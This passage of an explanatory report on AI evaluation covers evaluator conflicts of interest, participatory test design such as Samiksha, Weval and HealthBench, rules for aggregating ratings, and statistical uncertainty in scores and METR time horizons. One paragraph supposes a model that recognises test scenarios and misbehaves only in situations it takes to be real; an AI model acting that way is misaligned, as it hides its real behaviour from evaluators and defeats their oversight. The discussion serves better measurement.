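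A broad condition works only if evaluators recognise their own conflicts. Bak-Coleman also found that a contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies being assessed, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention this. The scientific journal PNAS avoids this problem by treating competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 could adopt the same rule without excluding former employees, whose knowledge of how developers work can be valuable. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

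Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1's ban on "organizational or financial control" of the evaluator applies to the company under evaluation but does not mention its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that another part of AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, and he has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. He points to stricter rules for American heart-disease guidelines, under which an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

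He also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The broad condition might cover these stakes, but the evaluator would have to consider them relevant and may not know what its donors own. A specific question about donors' stakes would at least make evaluators ask their donors about them.

These ties do not show that any finding was wrong, and Bak-Coleman's point is more about structure and public trust than anyone's intentions. It is also hard to predict how the ties would bias a report. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer a reassuring report, while a donor who fears an AI catastrophe might prefer an alarming one. Donors may have more influence over which questions evaluators study than over the findings, and a checklist about conflicts would not reveal that influence.

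### Who pays after an unwelcome finding?

An evaluator that gets its income from one developer may not survive losing that developer's goodwill. Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not exist yet.

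Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, and Accenture seems to fail the letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier developers. In Accenture's favour, a big consulting firm can more easily afford to lose a client than a small nonprofit can, and Accenture knows how large companies use AI. But a critical report could put two relationships with Anthropic at risk.

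Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs and providing equipment and a workplace. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but Transluce still needs OpenAI's cooperation for the larger assessment planned for 2027, much as METR needs good relationships with the companies it studies. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this kind of pressure, because the hope of future access can influence even an evaluator the company has never paid.

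The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. The paper objects that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. From 2028 an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits, but companies can usually choose the auditors they commission. A clearinghouse could go further if it also assigned evaluators to companies, so that an evaluator would not lose its next assignment for writing a harsh report. However, a company could still refuse to let the assigned evaluator in unless the evaluator had a legal right of entry.

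## How can affected people help to write an evaluation, and what happens when they disagree?

An evaluator who is independent of a company may still know little about the people who will use its product. Those people, such as patients or farmers, can supply some of that knowledge by taking part in the evaluation. Their influence depends on which decisions the organisers let them make.

### From rating answers to holding a veto

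Suppose the hospital asks its patients to help test the discharge chatbot. In the smallest role, patients rate only the answers the hospital shows them, on a scale it provides. If they write the test questions, they can raise concerns the staff hadn't thought of, but someone else still decides what counts as a good answer. If they set the rubric, they make that decision themselves. If they hold a veto, the hospital cannot use the chatbot on a ward until they agree.

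The best-known ranking of such roles comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) uses federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods to describe eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not really participation, because officials use meetings to win people's support or correct their attitudes. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people can hear and be heard, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens share in the decision only on the top three, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

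The roles in an evaluation match these rungs roughly.

| Role | What participants decide | What the organiser still decides | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating answers | Which answers are good | Questions, scale, how to combine ratings, release | Consultation |
| Writing tasks | What to ask | Scoring criteria, release | Consultation |
| Setting the rubric | What earns marks | How much the score counts | Placation, or partnership if the organiser cannot overrule them |
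| Holding a veto | Whether the system may go ahead | What to propose | Partnership or delegated power |

Arnstein calls consultation a sham when nothing else accompanies it, since it gives people no assurance that anyone will act on their views. Surveys can also miss what people would want if they knew their options. In repeated surveys, poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them did not know what else they could have asked for. Arnstein suggests that playgrounds might have ranked lower if the mothers had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. Similarly, if a patient rates ten chatbot answers for clarity, her ratings won't show whether she would rather have had a phone call from a nurse.

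Philadelphia's residents did better. Their federation of neighbourhood groups won five of the eleven seats on a policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for its own planners. The city's agency had to settle any differences with the residents before it could send a plan to the city council. This gave the residents a veto, though the council could still reject the plan. The money mattered too, because it gave them their own experts. A patients' group with a veto but no statistician would similarly struggle to tell a good test from a bad one.

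Tritter and McCallum (2006), in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, argue that Arnstein's ladder looks only at power. It ignores the different kinds of knowledge that patients and professionals bring to a health service, and the fact that some people value taking part for its own sake. One of Arnstein's own examples supports them. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who shopped at expensive local stores needed consumer education. The residents explained that these stores gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The residents were only consulted and could not have insisted on the change, but consulting them produced a better plan.

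Arnstein's ladder also treats citizens as one side and officials as the other. She acknowledged that neither side is a single bloc, but the ladder doesn't cover what to do when citizens disagree with each other.

### Samiksha: questions from Indian communities

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, developed an evaluation called Samiksha with Microsoft Research India and Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people to produce data. CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives an example of the problem Samiksha is meant to solve. A woman writes to a chatbot in a mixture of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safe but does not want to send him to jail. The chatbot replies in English and cites the relevant law. The answer is accurate and would probably pass most benchmarks, but a local counsellor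 might have given her a helpline number, or explained that a protection order would not mean sending her husband to jail.

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month pilot on health. The researchers first interviewed five civil society organisations, four of which already ran chatbots, about what people ask and what good answers look like. The organisations were not paid. The researchers then grouped the responses into themes, such as maternal health and senior care, and wrote sample questions. One was how to change gynaecologists without awkwardness when the current one tells the patient's mother everything.

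Karya then recruited 15 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam and paid them 10 rupees for each question they wrote. They wrote 810 questions on eight topics. They also adapted questions from the organisations' chatbot logs and later rated the answers of three language models.

Bhat, Hamna and colleagues consulted 14 organisations for *Samiksha*, the much larger full version, and collected 23,785 questions on health, law, education and finance in 11 languages. Language experts rejected questions that sounded as if they came from a textbook or exam.

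The researchers used the organisations' advice to write the rubric. Native speakers ticked any faults they found in an answer's content and language. In each category, an answer got 3 for no faults, 2 for one fault and 1 for more. They also rated, from 1 to 3, how far they would trust the answer and how well it showed an understanding of their local context. The overall score is the average of these four scores. For example, an answer with no content faults, one language fault, a 3 for local context and a rating of "trust after checking" (2) would get (3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 4 = 2.5.

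This average lets good grammar make up for a lack of trust, which not every participant would accept. The question about trust replaced a pilot question about factual accuracy, which non-experts found hard to judge. A confident wrong answer could still score well on trust. In a later workshop, health experts wanted firm limits on what a chatbot may say, such as no advice on dosage, but none of the four measures checks for this directly.

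GPT-5's results depended heavily on who judged the answers and how.

| Method | Top model | GPT-5's place |
|---|---|---|
| People scored single answers | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Last of 14 |
| People chose between two answers | Gemma-3-27B-Instruct | 2nd |
| AI judges scored single answers | GPT-5 | 1st |
| AI judges chose between two answers | GPT-5 | 1st |

Bhat and colleagues suspect that AI judges like something about GPT-5's style that people do not. But people also ranked GPT-5 near the top when they compared answers side by side, so that can't be the whole explanation, and the scoring method may be partly responsible. GPT-5's answers tended to be long and full of jargon. A rater looking for faults can find many in such an answer, while a rater choosing between two answers may forgive the faults of the more complete one. The ranks also exaggerate the differences, since only 0.25 points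 separated first from last when people scored single answers.

The written analysis may be more useful to a developer than the ranking. Some answers to Bengali questions from India recommended payment apps used in Bangladesh or cited Bangladeshi labour law. Nobody had told the models where the user was, so asking would have been better. An organisation from Nagaland, in north-east India, pointed out that models recommended technology courses when many young people there hoped to move to a bigger city and train in beauty and spa work.

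### Weval: contributors write the test

Samiksha's participants wrote the questions and applied the rubric, but the researchers made the final choices about scoring. Weval, another project of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), is a public platform that leaves those choices to contributors. CIP's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* gives doctors and teachers as examples of people who notice when a chatbot fails in their work but have no way to tell its developer.

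A contributor to Weval writes prompts and lists what a good answer should include or avoid. They can give more weight to the points that matter most. Weval then collects answers from several models, and an AI judge checks how well each answer covers the points. Contributors can keep the test for their own use or propose it for a public library. Weval's guide particularly encourages tests on subjects where failure could cause public harm, such as human rights and mental health crises.

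The weight given to each criterion can change the result of an evaluation. Suppose patients list six points that a discharge explanation should cover, and a chatbot covers all of them except which symptoms mean a patient should return to hospital. With equal weights, it scores 5 out of 6, or 83%. If the patients give that point three times the weight of each of the others, it scores 5 out of 8, or 63%.

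The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) describes a deliberation in which about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for testing AI for political bias. It reports more than 70% consensus across political groups on what counts as bias. People who agree on the criteria may still disagree about whether a particular answer meets them, and so score it differently.

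Weval's reliance on AI judges is a weakness, and CIP itself has published a warning that they are unreliable. A patient can write that an answer should be "respectful", but an AI model will decide what that means. In Samiksha, the correlation between people's rankings and AI judges' rankings was only 0.27, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Showing the judges examples of human ratings helped, and one judge then moved GPT-5 from first place to sixth.

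Weval contributors have a lot of control over their own test but none over the model. On Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, they would rank near the top for decisions about the test, but no higher than consultation for decisions about releasing the model.

### HealthBench: experts write the criteria

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gave a similar role to professionals. It recruited 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries to help build a set of 5,000 health conversations. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria for what the next answer should or should not contain, and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. There are more than 48,000 criteria.

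An AI model, GPT-4.1, judges which criteria an answer meets, and its marking agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with one another. The score is the points the answer earns divided by the most it could have earned. Suppose an answer could earn 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and could lose 5 for recommending a home remedy. An answer that recommends both the ambulance and the home remedy but doesn't ask about other symptoms gets 10 − 5 = 5 points out of 15, or 33%. When the benchmark was published, OpenAI's o3 model scored 60% overall and the older GPT-4o scored 32%.

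Physicians can judge medical accuracy, which Samiksha's data workers struggled with, and criteria written for each conversation can be far more detailed than a general rubric. But patients did not write the criteria. A physician may give 5 points for a full list of side effects that would frighten some patients out of taking their pills. OpenAI also chose the benchmark's themes, so the physicians had wide control over the marks but much less over its purpose.

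HealthBench and Samiksha suggest dividing the work. Physicians could write the criteria for accuracy, and patients could write those for clarity and tone. Somebody would then have to decide how many points each set of criteria was worth.

### Turning disagreement into a result

Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's answer as safe or unsafe, and a hospital will flag the answer if more than 50% of them call it unsafe. In Group A, 10% of the 70 raters call it unsafe. In Group B, 80% of the 30 raters do. That makes 7 + 24 = 31 votes for "unsafe", which is below the threshold.

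| Aggregation rule | Result | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69 safe, 31 unsafe | No |
| Average of all raters | 31% unsafe | No |
| Equal weight per group | (10% + 80%) / 2 = 45% unsafe | No |
| Chosen jury of 4 from A and 8 from B | 6.8 unsafe votes expected out of 12 | More often than not |
| Flag if any group's majority objects | 80% of B | Yes |
| Report the whole distribution | 10% of A, 80% of B | The decision-maker chooses |

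A majority vote works well if the question has a right answer and each rater, judging independently, is more likely than not to find it. Raters can use a vote to settle whether the chatbot named the warning symptoms, for example. But there may be no right answer about whether it was insulting, in which case the vote only shows which view more raters held.

The average keeps more information than the vote, which would give the same result for 31% as for 1%. But the average still depends on whom the organiser recruited. If the hospital had recruited 50 people from each group, the average would have been 45%, even if nobody had changed their mind. When ratings run from 1 to 3, as in Samiksha, averaging them also means assuming that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 2 to 3, and that everyone uses the scale in the same way.

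Giving each group equal weight stops the result from depending on how many people were recruited from each, but it makes each vote from B count 2.3 times as much as a vote from A. That may be fair if B's members face most of the harm, but it is harder to defend if B is just smaller. In the example, the answer still passes, although it would fail if the hospital's limit were 40%.

Flagging an answer when a majority of any one group objects protects a minority that the others would outvote. This rule is suitable only if a false alarm does little harm, and it is unreliable when groups are small. Suppose 20% of people in every group would call an answer unsafe, and the hospital asks five people from each of 20 groups. The chance that at least three of the five object is about 6% for any given group, but about 70% for at least one of the 20 groups. The result also depends on how the organiser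 draws the groups. If the hospital split the same 100 raters by age and 31% of each age group objected, the rule would not flag the answer.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) makes explicit whose judgement counts. Its system learns to predict how each individual in a large set of raters would judge a comment. The user then specifies the make-up of a jury, for example by gender or ethnicity, and the system draws jurors who fit and predicts their verdict. When content moderators chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. Somebody still has to defend the choice of jury, and because the jurors are simulated, they cannot object to how the system represents them.

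If evaluators report the whole distribution, they don't have to choose a rule during the evaluation. The hospital committee would see that most of B objects and could find out why, whereas a single percentage would not prompt it to ask. The committee would still have to decide whether to use the chatbot, so it would apply some rule, perhaps without writing it down.

### What happens to the neutral answers

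An aggregation rule can lose information even before anyone compares groups. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) discusses a project in Montréal in which 30 community organisations helped define what makes a public space inclusive. Over two years, participants produced 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. People then compared pairs of AI-generated images on these criteria, and the researchers used majority votes to turn the comparisons into training data for an image model.

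*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports 2,100 judgements by residents, of which 700 favoured the new model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. The new model's share is 33% if an evaluator counts the neutral judgements, which make up 52% of the total, and 70% if the evaluator leaves them out. A neutral judgement might mean that the resident found the images equally good, or could not tell from a picture whether a place would feel welcoming.

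Discussion can reduce disagreement without removing it. In related studies of Montréal streets, Mushkani found that structured deliberation brought people closer to agreement on some criteria, but they still disagreed about others. People agreed more about some visible features than about inclusivity.

### Do groups really differ about safety?

Some of the early evidence comes from the DICES dataset (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), in which many raters judged each conversation between a chatbot and a person trying to provoke it into unsafe answers. In one part of the dataset, more than 100 people from different age and ethnic groups in the United States rated the same 350 conversations. Most safety datasets at the time had a few raters per item and kept only the majority label, so nobody could check whether the raters who disagreed with the majority had anything in common.

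*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan and colleagues, 2023) found strong combined effects of ethnicity and gender on the safety ratings in DICES, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. An organiser who compared only men with women, or only one ethnic group with another, could have missed these effects.

The chatbot in DICES is long out of date, but newer work has also found differences between groups. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had a diverse pool of people rate images generated from 1,000 prompts. Demographic groups differed significantly in what they considered harmful, and these differences depended on the content.

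These are average differences. In the worked example, six members of group B thought the answer was safe, and a hospital that treated "B's view" as settled would ignore them.

### What social choice theory shows

Results in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's judgements or preferences, are fairly favourable to majority voting when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. With the hospital's 50% limit, the average of all raters gives the same verdict as a majority vote, so it also has these properties. Equal group weights do not treat all raters alike, and the any-group rule favours "unsafe" over "safe". An evaluator may have good reason to use either method, since harm may fall mainly on one group and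 missing an unsafe answer may be worse than raising a false alarm.

With three options, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose equal numbers of patients, nurses and doctors rank three chatbots. The patients prefer X to Y to Z, the nurses Y to Z to X, and the doctors Z to X to Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X, so no chatbot is the majority's favourite. Samiksha gives each model a single rating based on side-by-side comparisons, and a ranking built this way cannot show a cycle even if the votes contain one.

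Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from 1951, shows that no voting rule can fully resolve disagreements between people. Suppose a rule must turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. It should put X above Y if everyone does, and its ordering of X and Y should not depend on what people think of Z. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet these conditions copy one person's ranking and ignore everyone else's. Rules that use scores instead of rankings can escape the theorem, but only by assuming that one person's score of 3 is comparable with another's.

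Rubrics have a related problem, which Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed in 2002. Suppose an answer is acceptable only if it is both accurate and understandable.

| Rater | Accurate? | Understandable? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patient | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The answer passes if the hospital takes a vote on each criterion and then combines the results, but it fails if each rater reaches an overall verdict first and the hospital then combines those verdicts. The raters have all been consistent, so the organiser has to choose which order to use.

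*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that AI developers should draw on social choice theory when they combine people's feedback. Theorems in this field can't settle which rule to use, but they show what each rule gives up. The hospital should publish its rule for combining ratings before it sees them, because afterwards everyone will know which rule produces the result they want.

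### Who takes part, and at what cost?

Small panels can be badly unrepresentative. The 15 workers in the Samiksha pilot wrote questions about caring for older people, but all of them were between 19 and 36, and all but one had an undergraduate or graduate education. Giving participants more power does not solve this. Arnstein cites a 1968 government study of programmes for poor neighbourhoods. It found that the residents involved were more typical of the upwardly mobile working class than of the unemployed or the very poor.

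How representative the participants need to be depends on the purpose. If the hospital wants to know what share of its patients find an answer confusing, it needs a representative sample. If it wants to find failures that its staff have missed, one patient can be enough, just as one Bengali speaker from India could spot the wrong payment app. Hamna and colleagues planned to recruit a wider range of people as the project grew. The civil society organisations also contributed some knowledge of people who would never sign up for data work.

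Participation also takes time. The Montréal project took two years, and a developer may release several models in that time. But organisers can reuse questions and criteria on each new model, and the payments can be small. The pilot paid workers 10 rupees per question, so its 810 new questions cost less than $100. That figure leaves out the researchers' salaries and the unpaid time of the civil society organisations. Spending can be low because participants give their time for free. Arnstein quotes a woman who complained that the surveyor earned $3 an hour while her own washing didn't get done.

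### Weapons and other specialist subjects

Few people would want a public panel to write test questions about making a biological weapon. Most of the public could not judge the answers, and publishing the questions could help an attacker. A developer may also need to limit access to keep the test secret from future models.

These are convincing reasons to leave such tests to vetted specialists, but they do not apply to every choice around the tests. A panel would not need to see the test questions to discuss how much extra risk of an attack is acceptable in return for a model's benefits to medicine. It would have to rely on specialists to describe the risk, as a jury relies on expert witnesses.

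Evaluations of many other subjects need local knowledge more than secrecy. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* separates tests of capability, tests of risk, and tests of how a system performs in a particular setting, and finds the last kind the least developed. Matias and Price argue that people with lived experience can improve the science, including what researchers measure and how they interpret the results. They use healthcare cases to respond to the usual worries about subjectivity and reliability. Samiksha's trouble with accuracy ratings shows that these worries are sometimes justified, but also that organisers can respond by changing what they ask non-experts to judge.

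### Consultation without power

A company could invite patients to write a test, publish a photograph of the workshop and release the chatbot whatever the result. The patients would have lent the product some legitimacy and got nothing in return. Arnstein described a similar problem with advisory committees that "functioned mostly as letterheads".

One reply is that a public test has influence even without formal power, because journalists, buyers and rival developers can read the results. CIP relies on this when it argues that companies would struggle to dismiss hundreds of tests from around the world. It lists Anthropic and OpenAI as organisational partners. This may help its findings reach people who can act on them, but such ties make critics doubt an evaluator's independence.

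A veto would give participants firmer power, but a panel of 12 patients could then block a chatbot that would have helped thousands of others who had no say. Arnstein lists similar arguments against community control, including higher costs and the risk that opportunists take over, and she thinks they deserve to be taken seriously. A hospital could try something weaker, such as promising to answer the panel's objections in writing before it goes ahead, or letting the panel delay a launch but not stop it.

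### Categories fixed before participants arrive

Participants may influence an evaluation's answers without having any say in how its questions are framed. Mushkani argues that AI projects often settle their categories and aggregation rules before the people affected have "procedural standing", his term for being able to contest or change those decisions as well as supply data. A resident could then rate a street's safety repeatedly without being able to point out that "safe" means something different to a shopkeeper than to a teenager whom the police keep stopping.

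But every test has to simplify. Nobody could have compared thousands of images on 634 concepts, and two models couldn't be compared if the rubric changed with each participant. Mushkani accepts this and considers such simplification legitimate if its scope is limited, the organisers document their reasons and record dissent, and the people affected can appeal or ask for changes.

Some of this is easy to build into a test. Samiksha had a topic for questions that fitted no other topic, and its raters could answer that nobody in their area would ask the question. The hospital could go further and let patients add a criterion halfway through, then mark the earlier conversations again. It could do this only if it had kept the transcripts and its contract with the chatbot's developer allowed the pass mark to change.

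## How much uncertainty does an evaluation result carry?

A score is an estimate based on a limited number of tasks, whether patients, physicians or engineers wrote the criteria. Evaluators can calculate how much the score might change with a different choice of tasks, and error bars usually show only that uncertainty. Other errors can be larger, and most do not shrink when evaluators add more tasks.

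### Sampling error

Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of 200 test questions correctly. The standard error measures how far the score would typically move from one set of 200 questions to another. When each answer is either right or wrong, the formula is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of independent questions. Here it gives √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 74.5% to 85.5%. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the chatbot's true score, meaning its average over all the questions they could have asked. A hospital that requires 85% could not be sure that this chatbot falls short.

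The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but test questions often come in groups. If five questions concern the same discharge note and the chatbot misreads the note, it may get all five wrong. To allow for this, evaluators can multiply the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 200 questions give about as much precision as 67 independent ones. The standard error rises by a factor of √3 to 4.9 points, and the interval widens to about 70% to 90%.

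In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured this effect on tests that developers use. DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text, and its standard error tripled once Miller accounted for questions that share a passage. The standard error nearly doubled for MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages, but rose by only 10% for RACE-H, another reading test, so evaluators need to calculate the correction for each test.

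Some of the variation comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently when asked again. Evaluators can reduce this part by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, asking everything twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. Repetition cannot cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. An evaluator who counted 200 questions asked five times as 1,000 separate questions would get an error bar that is too small.

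### Comparing two models

Suppose a second chatbot answers 75% of the same 200 questions correctly. If evaluators know only the two averages, they have to combine the two standard errors, which gives 4.2 points. The first chatbot's 5-point lead has an interval from −3 to 13, so the second chatbot might really be better.

Evaluators can do better if they have the results for each question.

| | Second chatbot right | Second chatbot wrong |
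|---|---|---|
| First chatbot right | 145 | 15 |
| First chatbot wrong | 5 | 35 |

The chatbots got the same result on 180 questions, many of which were probably easy or hard for both. In a paired comparison, evaluators calculate the difference between the two scores on each question and then the standard error of those differences. Here the standard error is 2.2 points, and the interval for the lead runs from about 0.7 to 9.3. The evidence now favours the first chatbot, though not by much. Miller recommends paired comparisons whenever two models take the same test, because they require no extra testing. Buyers can rarely make these comparisons because they require the results for every question, and developers usually publish averages.

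Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how comparing averages can mislead. Galleon scores higher on only one of three tests, but that test has 5,000 questions, and the difference there is the only one that chance cannot easily explain. Someone counting wins would choose Dreadnought, which scores higher on the other two.

In Miller's worked examples of power analysis, a test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. With 198 questions asked once each, the difference would have to be about 13 points for the same chance of detection. Asking each question ten times lowers that to 7.5 points.

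### Small tests

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this method for tests with thousands of questions, but argue that it usually makes error bars far too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred.

The problem appears in the physics test TheoPhysEval, on which GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 answers right. Miller's formula, which assumes a bell curve, gives an interval from 94% to 102%, although the maximum score is 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from about 89.5% to 99.6%. The lower end matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on the model, and Miller's formula puts it more than four points too high.

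For the chatbot that scored 80% on 200 questions, the Wilson interval runs from 73.9% to 85.0%, only about half a point lower than Miller's at each end. Bowyer and colleagues also disagree with Miller less than their title suggests, since Miller's argument assumes a large number of questions. But Miller also applies the formula to a coding test with 164 questions, which is within the range they warn about. Their alternatives are easy to use and come with free software, so there is little reason to use the bell curve for a small test.

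### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the hospital runs 300 independent trials and the chatbot never gives dangerous advice. Miller's formula would give a standard error of zero, as if the hospital could be certain of the failure rate. Evaluators can instead calculate the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If the true rate is q, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when q is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this bound is 3 divided by the number of trials.

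A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. To lower the bound to one failure in 100,000 uses, the hospital would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

The failure rate in real use can be higher than the bound. The 300 trials might consist of 60 situations with five variations each. If all the variations of a situation succeed or fail together, the hospital has in effect run only 60 trials, and the bound is about 5%. If the marker overlooks half of all failures, the bound for 300 independent trials doubles to about 2%.

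The bound also applies only to uses that resemble the trials. Testers tend to write clear questions about problems they have thought of, while a patient might describe the wrong symptom. Someone trying to misuse a system will look for its weak points and keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. Other protections, such as a nurse's phone call, may stop some failures from causing harm, but the hospital would have to test those separately.

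### What error bars leave out

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is a good place to look for other errors because several researchers have examined it closely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

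Mistakes in marking can shift a score without widening its error bar. Suppose a model's true score is 80%, but the marker marks 5% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right. The measured score will be about 77%. With 10,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval will run from 76.2% to 77.8% and exclude the true score. Such mistakes can be common even in a benchmark written by specialists. Epoch AI's update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

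The time horizon depends on human completion times much as a score depends on an answer key. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, points out that METR treats these times as exact, although some come from only a few attempts and others are estimates. Including this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would matter much more, multiplying or dividing every horizon by 2.3. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon.

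Elicitation can make an even bigger difference. GPT-6.2 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores differed by almost 30 points between the adapted and standard setups. METR guards against poor elicitation by adjusting its setup on a small set of practice tasks before running the main test.

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises nine out of ten test scenarios, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.5%, and running more scenarios will make that figure more precise without correcting it. Evaluators can vary how obvious the test is and see whether behaviour changes, but even their least obvious scenario may look like a test to the model, so the size of the error is hard to estimate.

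Error bars do not cover poor construct validity either. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong at Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam had to convert scores on Epoch's index into time horizons, and because employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do. If more than a fifth of their requests were impossible, even a perfect model could not reach 80%. Some gap is still to be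 expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs depend on context and other people. METR also found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

The units of a measure can make unequal improvements look equal. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

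### When the tasks become too easy

A test loses its value when models solve nearly all of it, because it can no longer measure how much better the strongest models are. A percentage score can hide this, because its standard error shrinks as the score approaches 100%, which looks like better evidence. On 200 questions, a model that gets 98% has a standard error of 1 point, compared with 2.8 points for one that gets 80%.

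The uncertainty is easier to see on METR's scale. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discussed METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do most of the tasks, and there were too few long ones to show where it would begin to fail. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

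*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's capability update of 20 November 2026 by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added harder tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks let METR measure stronger models, but most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Paying several experts to spend a week or more on the same task is expensive, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two directly affects the horizon.

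METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". METR still did not consider any of the designs good enough to use. Tasks like this are less likely to become too easy soon, but there are only a few of them and the scores depend on who gives them. Standard errors don't measure the uncertainty that comes from such judgements, or from the judgement behind METR's November estimate of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic.

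### A null result in a biology laboratory

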